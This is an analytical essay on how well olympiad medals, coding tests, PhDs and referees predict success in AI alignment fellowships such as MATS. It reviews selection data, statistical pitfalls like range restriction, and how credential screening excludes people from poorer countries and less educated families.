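Mathematicians have long warned that research differs from contests. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told contestants at the 2001 IMO that moving to research was like moving from a sprint to a marathon. He added that someone creating new mathematics can't be sure what they are trying to prove, or whether it is true. Terence Tao, who won both an IMO gold medal and a Fields Medal, has advised students not to expect research problems to be as neat as olympiad problems.

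Agarwal and Gaule list similar differences between the IMO and research. An IMO problem has a known solution, and contestants must find it quickly, without books or colleagues. Research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the IMO does not test.

Knowing that a short solution exists helps olympiad contestants considerably. A contestant who has filled four pages with algebra can conclude that they have missed something and start again. A researcher with four pages of algebra may be on the right track or may be trying to prove something false, and deciding when to give up is a large part of the job. Researchers also have to judge whether a problem is worth solving, which contestants never have to do.

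Yet all of these differences also exist between the IMO and research in pure mathematics, where IMO scores do predict output, so they can't make a medal uninformative. Either the contest measures an ability that research also needs, or people who do well in it tend to have other useful qualities, such as a willingness to think about one problem for hours. The differences do explain why IMO scores account for less than 10% of the variation in contestants' publications.

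### From mathematics to alignment

We should expect IMO scores to predict alignment research less well than they predict mathematics research, because alignment research is less like the IMO. A mathematician can usually establish that a proof is correct, and colleagues will agree, but a researcher who trains a model to be more honest may not be able to tell whether it has become honest or has only learned to pass the test. Much of alignment research is also turning a vague worry into a question that an experiment could answer.

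The evidence applies best to theoretical alignment work, where people try to prove what an AI system will do under stated assumptions. This takes the same kind of reasoning as research mathematics, and a high IMO score is good evidence that someone can do it. The harder part is often choosing assumptions that real systems satisfy. The contest doesn't test this, so someone with a high score can still end up proving difficult theorems about a kind of AI that nobody will ever build.

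Most alignment projects are experimental, and the evidence that olympiad results predict success in experimental research is mixed. In the 2024 draft by Agarwal and colleagues, IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than participants in the informatics or physics olympiads won in all fields combined. This could mean that the IMO measures something general. It may also reflect the contest's age (it began in 1959) and its much larger pool of students.

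Difficult contests may not predict research success in every subject. By 2023, chemistry olympiad contestants had won one major prize and biology olympiad contestants none. Research in both subjects depends on laboratories, money and long experiments, which could make contest skill less important. But the biology olympiad started only in 1990, so its first contestants may have been too young to have won the top prizes in biology.

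Experimental alignment projects depend on code, computing power and patience with messy data. Mathematics helps people understand how models learn and notice when a statistical argument is wrong, but mathematical ability does not show that they can find a bug in a training run. MATS mentors still seem to value mathematics, since it had the second-largest weight in the formula that best reproduced their choices of fellows. However, those choices reflect what mentors look for, rather than which fellows did well.

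Agarwal and colleagues mention that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads. Such examples do little to settle whether olympiad results predict research output, because they have the same weakness as the success stories about researchers without PhDs.

A 26-year-old applicant with an olympiad medal won it at least six years ago and has usually done something since that a reviewer can examine. Agarwal and Gaule showed that IMO scores helped predict research output even among people who had attended the same graduate school. They did not test whether the scores would improve the predictions of someone who had read those people's theses. When an applicant is 19 and has done no research, a reviewer has little else to go on, and a high IMO score is one of the better signs of mathematical ability available.

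## Do programming contests and coding tests predict research performance?

Success in programming contests probably correlates with research ability, but there is less evidence for this than for mathematics contests. Many more applicants take coding tests. The best evidence on these comes from MATS, where scores helped predict which applicants the programme admitted but not how mentors later rated them.

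### What contests and coding tests measure

Each country can send up to four secondary school students to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) require countries to choose them with a test of both programming and problem solving. Under IOI 2020's *Competition Rules*, contestants had five hours on each of two days to solve three tasks, and an automatic grader ran their programs. The organisers of IOI 2010 designed all the tasks to be algorithmic, meaning that the hard part is usually finding a fast enough method.

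In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and recent finals have had ten or more problems, according to ICPC. Judges accept or reject each attempt. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time, including a 20-minute penalty for most rejected attempts at a problem it eventually solves. More than 60,000 students competed in the 2026 season, so "ICPC contestant" on a CV could mean a world finalist or someone who came last in a regional round.

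Contestants get practice at debugging. When the judges reject a program, they tell the team only what kind of failure it was, such as a wrong answer or a program that ran too slowly, and the team has to find the bug. The team at least knows there is a bug, whereas a faulty machine-learning experiment often runs to the end and produces a believable number. If some of the test questions have leaked into the training data, the result will look better than it should. The researcher has to suspect a problem before debugging can start, and each new attempt may take a day and use a lot of computing power.

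Timed coding tests and programming contests both have problems set by someone else, a time limit and automatic marking, but they may test quite different skills. MATS used a CodeSignal test that consists of one project in four stages, with a limit of 90 minutes. In an example from CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021), the candidate builds a simple file store, then adds search, file expiry and a way to restore an earlier state. Candidates who organise their code badly at the start will struggle to extend it. CodeSignal deliberately leaves out complex algorithms such as dynamic programming, which are standard in contests. An experienced software engineer could therefore do very well on this test without being able to solve any IOI task.

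In a comment on a blog post by Arpa, another competitive programmer, a former ICPC world champion and IOI gold medallist discussed what carries over from contests to a job. The most useful algorithm the champion needed in six and a half years at the social network VK was binary search, which is elementary. The champion thought that contestants quickly lose bad habits, such as using one-letter variable names, once they have to read other people's code. Fast programmers who write somewhat messy code can be very good at prototypes and experiments, which make up much of the code in a short alignment project.

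### What became of informatics contestants

Agarwal and colleagues, whose study is described in the previous section, also checked how many of the top 100 scorers at each of five olympiads in 2000 later earned a PhD. The share was 46% in informatics, 48% in biology, 65% in mathematics, and 66% in both physics and chemistry. The 19-point gap between informatics and mathematics is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single year.

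IOI contestants had won 10 of the major prizes in the 2024 draft, while IMO contestants had won nearly 90. These counts favour the IMO, which began 30 years earlier and has larger teams. Relative to the number of medallists, the IOI came second among the five olympiads. IOI medallists were about 10 times as likely to win a prize as graduates of ten leading universities, and IMO medallists about 30 times as likely. For gold medallists, the figures were 17 times for the IOI and 70 times for the IMO.

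Careers in industry are an obvious explanation for the lower share of PhDs. A very good programmer can get a well-paid, interesting job with a first degree or none, while someone who wants to do pure mathematics for a living nearly always needs a doctorate. Vitalik Buterin, who won an IOI bronze medal, later created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, an achievement that a list of science prizes would miss.

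The smaller share of informatics contestants who took PhDs probably doesn't explain the whole gap in prizes. If it did, IOI medallists would have won prizes at about 70% of the rate of IMO medallists (46 divided by 65), but they won at about a third of the rate. Age may account for some of the rest, since the rates cover people who competed between 1980 and 2003, and the IOI only began in 1989. The IMO may also be better at finding future researchers.

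Agarwal and colleagues do not explain the difference in PhDs or report what the other 54% did instead. A better test would follow IOI contestants who took PhDs in computer science and check whether the higher scorers published more, as Agarwal and Gaule did for mathematics. Lacking a PhD is also a poor measure of failure in alignment, because the labs hire engineers without one.

### Norvig's remark about Google

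People who distrust contest results often cite Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google. In a talk that circulated widely in 2015, he said he was surprised that winning a programming contest "was actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". According to the blog post *Berkson's paradox* (2015), he suggested that winners are used to hacking together a solution quickly and moving on.

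Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, writes in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* that a team at Google built a machine-learning model in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees predicted good performance. Participation in programming contests got a negative score, but the data were poor. The model did not distinguish between someone who had won a major international contest and someone who had lost an easy regional one, so it could not show how winners in particular performed.

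The features also overlapped, which makes the score for any one of them hard to interpret. In an advertising model Furrow once worked on, a click seemed less likely when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany, perhaps because another feature, a German user seeing a German word in the advertisement, already accounted for the positive effect. He also recalls that senior engineers harshly criticized the hiring study and that Google shut the project down, though he warns that this is hearsay.

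Norvig later withdrew the claim. Around December 2020 he wrote, in a statement quoted under Arpa's post, that the correlation had existed in a small initial dataset and disappeared with more data. He concluded that anyone who studies enough rare events will find a few spurious correlations "about which you can make up a story".

So Norvig's remark is no longer evidence that contest winners make worse engineers. The larger dataset also doesn't show that contest results are useless for hiring, because Google could measure job performance only among people it had hired. If Google gave contest wins too much weight in hiring, selection bias could have hidden a real advantage or even reversed it.

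Furrow thinks Google was too generous to contest winners in the early 2000s, and gives himself as an example. He got an internship after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam. Suppose contest winners who applied would have performed at 5 out of 10 on average, and other applicants at 4. If Google gave the winners easy interviews, those it hired might average 6, while people hired through the stricter interviews might average 7. Contest winners would then be better than other applicants on average, but those Google hired would be worse than its other employees.

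*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes a simulation of the same problem. Contest skill and job performance were slightly positively correlated among applicants. Among the people the simulated company hired, the correlation was almost 0.2 when the company hired perfectly and negative when it put too much weight on contests.

In an earlier interview, quoted in *Interviewing* (2010), Norvig said that getting the worst possible score from one of Google's interviewers was among the best indicators of later success there. Presumably Google hired people with such a score only when something else about them was outstanding, so the finding doesn't imply that a company should look for applicants who fail an interview.

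### The coding test at MATS

MATS has much better data on its coding test than Google had on contests. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, and cohorts 7, 8 and 9 all used the same CodeSignal test. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one winter 2026 applicant reports spending two of their 22 application hours on the test.

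MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with two outcomes, admission to the programme and the mentors' later ratings:

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | -0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | -0.18 |
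| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

The AUCs may slightly overstate the test's predictive power, because MATS recorded a zero for anyone it marked as having cheated. Among the people MATS admitted, higher scores were not associated with higher ratings.

MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox" and considers it a robust finding. In May 2026, MATS's overall analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less emphasis. An earlier MATS comment, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, had instead listed CodeSignal scores among the signs that its fellows' technical ability was increasing.

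### Is the test really useless?

Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows, so the margin of error on each correlation is roughly 0.25 either way. The average correlation across the three cohorts is about -0.09, with an error range of about -0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive relation among fellows is very unlikely.

The relation among applicants could still be better than that. The coding score was one of the things MATS considered in these rounds, so someone with a low score generally needed other strengths to get in. We can estimate roughly how much this matters. Suppose that all the measures follow bell curves, and that MATS admits the top 10% of applicants according to some overall judgement. Suppose also that this judgement correlates at 0.42 with the coding score, which would produce an AUC of about 0.73, and at 0.5 with later performance. Then:

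| Correlation of coding score with performance, all applicants | Expected correlation among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0 | -0.21 |
| 0.1 | -0.09 |
| 0.2 | +0.03 |
| 0.3 | +0.15 |

Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.1 between test scores and performance among applicants best fits the average at MATS, though anything from 0 to about 0.2 would fit. If the overall judgement correlates with performance at only 0.3, the best fit drops to about 0.03. The test may be slightly useful for choosing among applicants, but these data don't justify putting much weight on it.

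The separate ratings also look like the product of a trade-off in admissions:

| Mentor's rating of | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | -0.06 | -0.12 | +0.08 |
| Research execution | -0.09 | -0.08 | -0.04 |
| AI safety knowledge | -0.18 | -0.33 | +0.05 |
| Alignment with the mission | -0.29 | -0.33 | -0.14 |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent, and most of them are. The exception is the correlation with mission alignment, which is negative in every cohort and averages about -0.25, so it is hard to attribute to chance. Good programmers may care less about AI safety, or the correlation may come from selection bias, if MATS admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment. A coding test ought to predict the research execution rating best, but its correlations with that rating are close to zero.

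The mentors' ratings are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and an 8 from a generous mentor may mean the same as a 6 from a strict one. The comparison also excludes more than a quarter of the rated fellows, because they had no coding score.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares applicants' CodeSignal scores with their results on a five-hour take-home research-engineering test, which don't depend on mentors' impressions. A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave the test in the summer 2026 round, and 87 people finished it. The correlation was 0.15, with a margin of error from -0.08 to +0.36. It would probably be higher among all applicants, because these 87 had already passed several filters. Even so, it is surprisingly low for two tests that both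 involve writing code, which suggests that a general coding test is a poor substitute for a test of research engineering.

### Applicants who advanced on their coding scores

In the summer 2026 round, MATS used a different CodeSignal test, built around a chatbot service, and did not count it towards the composite score. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, scores on this test predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.61, among the 676 empirical applicants who reached that stage and had a coding score. Adding the test to the composite raised the AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688, which could easily be chance.

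MATS advanced 14 applicants who would otherwise have been eliminated in the central cut, because their coding scores were in the top 10%. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with the 14 applicants who had the lowest composite scores among those who advanced normally. Streams ranked five of the first group and none of the second. MATS concludes that advancing people on their coding scores added clear value.

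The comparison is less convincing than it sounds because the 14 weakest regular entrants had an average composite score of 0.06, while the 14 strong coders averaged 2.55. That is slightly above the 2.46 average for all empirical applicants at that stage, so it is odd that MATS would have cut them at all. They should arguably be compared with everyone at that stage, 19% of whom were ranked by streams. Streams ranked five of the 14 strong coders (36%), but if their true chance had been 19%, five or more would still have been ranked about one time in ten.

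Being ranked also means only that at least one stream wanted the person. In the three earlier cohorts, the coding test predicted this kind of approval fairly well but did not predict performance at all, so more approval in 2026 doesn't contradict the earlier finding. Contradicting it would require mentors' ratings of the strong coders who joined the programme, and MATS did its analysis before those ratings existed. Ratings of at most five people would be weak evidence anyway.

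MATS still uses a coding assessment but has since changed what it tests. An applicant for autumn 2026 reports in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that the test was mainly about writing good evaluations of a language model's outputs, with help from an AI assistant. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the scores posted on Reddit, but still got a place in OpenAI's stream. The new test is closer to many alignment researchers' daily work, so it could predict their performance better than the old one did.

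## What do alignment fellowship records show about credentials?

The most direct evidence comes from MATS, which can compare people's applications with how they later did as fellows. Its records suggest that applications only weakly predict mentors' ratings, and they don't show how much a PhD matters. In these records, applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation have the clearest advantage in getting selected, but that may not mean they do better research.

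### Where the MATS figures come from

MATS's selection data appear in a set of 31 unsigned analyses, dated 10 May 2026, on a website separate from the main MATS site. The analyses are very probably MATS's own work, since whoever wrote them had individual applicants' scores, mentors' ratings and replies to an alumni survey. A colleague credited in them also has the same first name as the person who runs applications at MATS, and the numbers of fellows and mentors match MATS's public figures for summer 2026. But MATS does not seem to have endorsed or discussed the analyses in public.

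Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them. MATS writes that application features explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 34% for one cohort and 26% for another. MATS also describes referees from government as a bad sign, although applicants who had one did better than those who didn't. In the alumni survey, it ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, although more respondents named skills. The same survey table lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at frontier AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations, which looks like a coding error.

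A language model may have written much of the MATS report. The notes mention errors fixed "during the run" and a fault saved to "project memory", which is how AI coding agents tend to describe their work. That would explain why the prose sometimes doesn't match the numbers. The tables are probably more reliable, but one of the bugs that MATS reports fixing would have silently emptied several columns of data, and there could be others that nobody caught. MATS also ran 31 analyses without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the findings are likely to be due to chance.

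### Predicting mentors' ratings

For each of three cohorts, MATS tried to predict fellows' average mentor ratings from their applications. It used their coding scores, their level of education, and separate counts of the skills and topics on their CVs that a language model had labelled "familiar", "applied" and "expert". For cohorts 8 and 9, MATS added human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

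Researchers usually report the result of such a model as R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors together explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). MATS got R² values of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26.

These figures are too flattering. The model chooses whatever weights best fit the fellows it is given, so it fits their luck as well. If the two or three fellows without a degree happened to get generous mentors, the model would treat having no degree as an advantage. Every extra predictor is another opportunity for this. If k predictors have nothing to do with the outcome, a model fitted to n people will still have an average R² of

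k / (n − 1)

Adjusted R² is a standard correction that removes the part luck would be expected to add. Applying both formulas to MATS's figures gives:

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | Average R² if the predictors were useless | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | -0.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

So in cohort 7 the application predicted no better than chance. The result for cohort 8 is hard to attribute to luck, but nine useless predictors would do as well as those in cohort 9 about one time in ten. Luck may have contributed more than this, because the overview in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller samples for two of the cohorts (37 fellows instead of 57, and 58 instead of 67).

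On the other hand, range restriction and mentors' differing standards both lower R², so the application may be more useful than it appears from the table. MATS concludes that a scoring system can at most identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth of applicants is mostly guesswork. That seems about right for these features, but the data can't really test the first claim, because MATS rejected the lowest-scoring applicants and never saw them work.

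No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. The reviewers' score for research independence seemed useful in both cohorts that had it. The coding score was not useful.

The model treated education as a single scale with four levels, from no college to a doctorate. It gave each step up the same effect, so going from a master's to a doctorate counted as much as going from no college to a bachelor's degree. The model therefore can't estimate the effect of a PhD separately, and it wouldn't show if a PhD helped and a master's didn't.

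MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives a rough idea of how much education could have added, because it left out education and the coding score. Without them, R² was 0.20 in cohort 8 and 0.21 in cohort 9. Including both raised R² by about 0.05 in cohort 9, where two useless predictors would have raised it by about 0.03. They seem to have added 0.14 in cohort 8, but 19 fellows had also dropped out of the sample, so the figures aren't really comparable. Education might have mattered in cohort 8, but there is no sign that it did in cohort 9.

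For reading a CV, the comparison favors human scores over counts of skills and topics. The three counts had an R² of 0.05 in cohort 8 and 0.06 in cohort 9, barely above the 0.04 and 0.05 expected from three useless predictors. The four human scores had an R² of 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 expected from four useless predictors. After adjusting for what useless predictors would explain by chance, the human scores explain about 12% of the variation in both cohorts, a correlation of about 0.35 with mentors' ratings.

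This fits Schmidt and Hunter's finding that judging what applicants have achieved works much better than giving fixed points for schooling and experience. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to its newer system, whose full version turns the counts into more detailed scores. The human reviewers also saw the applicants' credentials, and a doctorate may have led some of them to give a high score for research independence. The result therefore shows that counting the items on a CV is a poor way to use credentials, not that credentials are useless.

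The newer system's composite score has had one outside check so far. Among the 87 applicants who finished the take-home research-engineering test, MATS found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the test result, with a margin of error from -0.17 to +0.26. This doesn't support the composite, but it is only weak evidence against it, because MATS had already used the composite to choose who reached the test.

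In a cruder comparison across cohorts, doctorates became more common among applicants between cohorts 6 and 9, but mentors' ratings of fellows showed little trend. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for those four cohorts. However, mentors may well grade fellows against each other rather than against earlier cohorts, and the fellows' degrees may not have changed in step with the applicants'.

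### Predicting publications

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used the same kinds of features to predict which fellows would have at least one publication. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in each of four cohorts, which seems quite good.

MATS measured the AUC on the same fellows it had used to fit the model. In cohort 9 it had nine predictors and 87 fellows, only 13 of whom had published. By a standard approximation, nine useless predictors would on average produce an AUC of about 0.75 with that sample, which is what MATS got. In cohort 8 it fitted nine predictors to just 21 fellows. The margins of error are wide (0.56 to 0.97 for cohort 8) and don't correct for this problem. MATS acknowledges that the AUCs would probably be lower for new people. The difference may be large enough to make the reported AUCs almost uninformative.

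The samples are also odd. MATS assigned each fellow to the last cohort they took part in, and people who stayed on for the extension, which lasts six months or more, seem to have had a separate label. The models for cohorts 6, 7 and 8 therefore appear to cover only those who left after the main programme:

| Cohort | Left after the main programme | Of whom published | Stayed for the extension | Of whom published |
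|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 62% | 33 | 94% |
| 7 | 27 | 70% | 46 | 80% |
| 8 | 21 | 48% | 75 | 63% |

Fellows who get the extension are probably more promising to begin with, and they have much more time to finish a paper, so it isn't surprising that they publish more. But a model that excludes them misses many of the successes it was supposed to predict.

In cohorts 8 and 9, the only ones with scores from human reviewers, the score for past publications contributed most to the prediction. This result is more credible than the AUCs because it appeared in both cohorts and because past output also predicts later output among PhD students. Some of the later papers may have been under way before the fellowship began. Reviewers had to judge the publication record, so it is not quite a credential, but they could have scored a list of papers without reading any of them.

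An older survey allows a rough check on how often people without a PhD publish. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Twenty per cent of respondents had a PhD, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. MATS did not split the second figure by degree, but even if every respondent with a PhD had published, about 60% of the others must have done so too. Most respondents who had published therefore had no PhD. These figures count posts on the forum LessWrong, which were the most common type of publication, and alumni who had published were probably more likely to reply.

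### Referees from inside the field

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* grouped summer 2026 applicants' referees by employer. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The figures were 10.2% for applicants with a referee in the AI industry and 8.3% for those without one.

Part of these gaps comes from 412 applicants with no classified referee, only three of whom were ranked. Many of them had been rejected before references came into it. MATS's counts allow a fairer comparison with other applicants who had at least one referee. The table sets this beside the mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in cohort 9, which come from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*:

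| Referee's workplace | Ranked, with this type | Ranked, others with a referee | Mean rating, with this type | Mean rating, other fellows | Fellows with this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 8.9% | 7.65 | 7.31 | 32 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 9.7% | 7.18 | 7.67 | 40 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 10.4% | 7.19 | 7.52 | 21 |
| University, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 10.6% | 7.90 | 7.38 | 9 |
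| Other industry | 4.4% | 11.6% | 7.15 | 7.46 | 5 |

In this comparison, applicants with a referee at an AI company were no longer more likely to be ranked than applicants with any other kind of referee. The advantage of having a referee at an AI safety organisation is smaller than it first looked, but it is still large and can't plausibly be chance.

It is much less clear that these applicants do better work. In cohort 9, fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation got ratings about a third of a point higher. But half of all ratings in that cohort fell between 6.75 and 8.25, so a gap of that size between groups of 32 and 54 people could easily be luck. When MATS added this type of referee to the four human scores, R² stayed at 0.183. MATS suggests that the reviewers had already picked up the same information, perhaps when they scored motivation to work on AI safety.

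Fellows with a referee from university AI research did about half a point worse than the others. This is the closest the records come to a result about academic training, but it is weak evidence. With eight types of referee, one gap of this size is not surprising. Selection bias could also explain it, if a professor's support got some people admitted who were weaker in other ways.

A letter from a referee in the field is more than a credential, but reviewers can use the referee's employer as one, since it is listed on the form and they can see it without opening the letter. MATS values it as a very quick way to check for a sign that someone is already in the field. Used that way, it works much like a famous university. Mentors could see the references when they ranked applicants, so some of the advantage of having such a referee may come from mentors trusting a familiar name.

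Fellowships also provide credentials, such as references. In the alumni survey, 21 people named a reference from their mentor among the ways MATS had helped them, and 30 named a stronger CV. A mentor's reference from one programme can then help someone get into the next.

The field is not closed to outsiders, though. Among 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships in AI safety and related fields, only 12% had done another fellowship first; at MATS, 15% had. In the summer 2026 round, 140 of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation. Requiring such a referee would have had a recall of 26%, excluding about three quarters of the applicants the programme's mentors wanted.

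### Records from other programmes

Few other programmes have published anything comparable. The best-known example is a discussion fellowship run by students at Yale to introduce people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The organisers interviewed applicants and scored them on several criteria. They then noticed that a few people who had barely got in became extremely involved, so they compared the scores with how engaged each fellow later was with the group. McCurdy and Woodside report finding no correlation in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*.

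The cohorts were small, with about 15 fellows in at least some of them, so the margins of error were wide. In spring 2020, the correlation could have been anywhere from -0.67 to +0.66. Combining the four cohorts with published intervals gives an average correlation close to zero, with a margin of error of about a third either way. These data can't exclude a correlation of 0.3, which would have been useful.

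Commenters also raised range restriction and selection bias. One pointed out that height is only weakly related to pay among professional basketball players, yet teams aren't wrong to choose tall people. The organisers replied that in some terms they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed, so the fellows were not a very select group. This answers the objection well for those terms, but not for the summer of 2020, when they interviewed 40. They could not follow the rejected applicants instead, because they knew of only about three who had ever become involved, all after applying again. They took a better approach the following autumn by admitting everyone they interviewed, which would let them compare scores with outcomes across the whole range.

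At a similar group at the London School of Economics, total application scores did not predict engagement with the group either, but they did predict how well fellows contributed to discussions. Nearly all of this predictive power came from the interview, which was itself a group discussion and so resembled the fellowship. A score for career prospects, based on factors such as very high grades and impressive activities on the CV, did not predict overall performance. When the organisers split the total score into its parts, R² for overall performance rose from about 0.35 to 0.69, but extra predictors would have raised it anyway in such a small class.

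Neither group was choosing researchers. Engagement with a student society depends on things like free evenings and friends in the group, and has little to do with whether someone can run an experiment. The results are a reason to check whether a selection process works, but they provide almost no evidence about how well credentials predict alignment research ability.

Programmes closer to alignment research don't seem to have published their participants' outcomes by credential. These include ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering for alignment, and the mentored research programmes SPAR, LASR Labs and Pivotal. Anthropic has reported the share of its past fellows who went on to full-time jobs there, but it doesn't split that figure by degree or background.

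## Whom does screening by credentials leave out?

Screening by a rare credential leaves out most of the strong applicants, even if the people who hold it are unusually good. It also tends to leave out people from poorer countries and less educated families, and a filter on olympiad medals would let through far fewer women than men. There is much less evidence on whether a broader intake would improve alignment research.

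### What a medal filter loses

Take another invented pool, this time of 2,000 applicants:

| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a medal | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Without one | 88 | 1,852 | 1,940 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Five percent of all applicants are strong, compared with 20% of medallists, so a medallist is four times as likely to be strong as a random applicant. But selecting only medallists excludes 88 of the 100 strong applicants.

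How much this matters depends on the number of places and on what the programme could do instead. Suppose that it could give everyone a short work test, which 60 of the strong applicants and 190 of the others would pass. Of the 250 who pass, 24% are strong, so the test is only slightly more precise than the medal. These are the numbers of strong people the programme should expect to admit:

| Method | 10 places | 120 places |
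|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 6 |
| Take medallists first, then others at random | 2 | 15 |
| Choose at random among those who pass the test | 2.4 | 29 |

When the programme has 120 places, the test finds about twice as many strong people as selecting by medals, because there are only 60 medallists and the programme has to fill the other 60 places almost at random. With only 10 places, the test hardly seems worth the trouble of marking 2,000 scripts.

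MATS, with about 120 fellows, is close to the larger case, but each of its mentors has only one or two places and might sensibly prefer a medallist. If a hundred mentors all do this, they will compete for the same 60 people and overlook the same 88, which can be bad for the field even if the filter works well for each mentor.

Low recall also matters more when the work is varied. If 20 of the 100 strong applicants would be best at policy or computer security, where a mathematics medal is of little use, the 12 strong medallists may include none of them.

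Besides missing able people, a programme that filters by credentials may end up with a narrower range of ideas and methods, and may discourage people without the credentials from applying.

### Who gets the chance to earn a credential

An olympiad contestant's country affects what they go on to do with their ability. Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. A reviewer who compared two such people by their papers would probably underrate the one from the poorer country.

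Getting to the IMO also depends on where someone grows up. According to *The Talent Equation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2025), about 90% of young people live in developing economies, but all of Africa has produced three IMO gold medallists, compared with 86 for Romania. India rose from 52nd place in 2017 to fourth in 2024, which Agarwal and Gaule credit to better ways of finding and training talented students. Rankings vary from year to year because a team has only six members, but luck is unlikely to explain a rise of 48 places. Indian teenagers are also unlikely to have become that much more able in seven years, so many who could have won medals in earlier years presumably never had the chance.

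Family background matters within countries too. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Novosad, Asher and colleagues, 2024) ranks the fathers of 715 Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics by the typical income and education of their occupations. The average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. If laureates came equally from all families, both averages would be 50.

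If all laureates came from the top 20 to 26% of families, with equal chances for everyone in that group, their average percentile would be between 87 and 90. By roughly this reasoning, Novosad and colleagues conclude that over three quarters of the children with the greatest scientific potential never fulfilled it. This assumes that such potential is equally common in all families. They acknowledge that genes might explain part of the pattern, and that some of the missing scientists may have done valuable work in other fields, but doubt that this explains most of it.

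The average income percentile of laureates' fathers within their own countries has fallen from 92 to 85 since 1900, so opportunity there has spread somewhat. On a worldwide income scale, the average laureate's father is at the 95th percentile, and this has barely changed. These figures reflect every influence on who wins, from childhood nutrition to the prize committee's decisions, so they can't show how much of the lost talent is due to screening by credentials.

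Class still matters among people with the same credential. In *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) used a large US survey of people with doctorates, covering 1993 to 2021. Among people from the same university and field, they compared those whose parents had no four-year degree with those who had a parent with a non-PhD graduate degree, such as one in law or medicine. Both groups were equally likely to become tenured academics, but among those with tenure, the first group was 10% less likely to work at a highly research-intensive university (a gap of about 4 percentage points).

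Academics from less educated families worked at lower-ranked universities, and differences in research output explained at most two fifths of that gap. Stansbury and Rodriguez think the likely causes are contacts and familiarity with academia's unwritten rules, though they couldn't test this directly. Academics from these families had fewer co-authors, and they received fewer citations and National Science Foundation grants than expected from their publications. A reviewer who goes by an applicant's current employer will therefore slightly underrate such people on average. The gap is small compared with the differences between individuals, so it doesn't justify a large adjustment for any one applicant.

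### Which parts of an application favour the better-off?

A programme that wants to rely less on credentials should know which alternatives are less unequal. *Mentored research experiences bridge the wealth gap in PhD admissions*, by David, Teplitskiy and colleagues, studied applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. It measured wealth by matching applicants' home addresses to property records and estimating how much of the home the family owned outright. It then estimated how much of wealthier applicants' higher chance of admission was explained by each part of the application.

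The table shows the estimated change in the chance of admission, in percentage points:

| Part of the application | Parent with a graduate degree rather than a bachelor's | Home equity at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative GRE score | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Verbal GRE score | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Undergraduate grades | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Rank of undergraduate university | +0.5 | +0.6 |
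| Referees' citation records | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Having a publication | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Mentored research programme | -0.4 | -0.1 |

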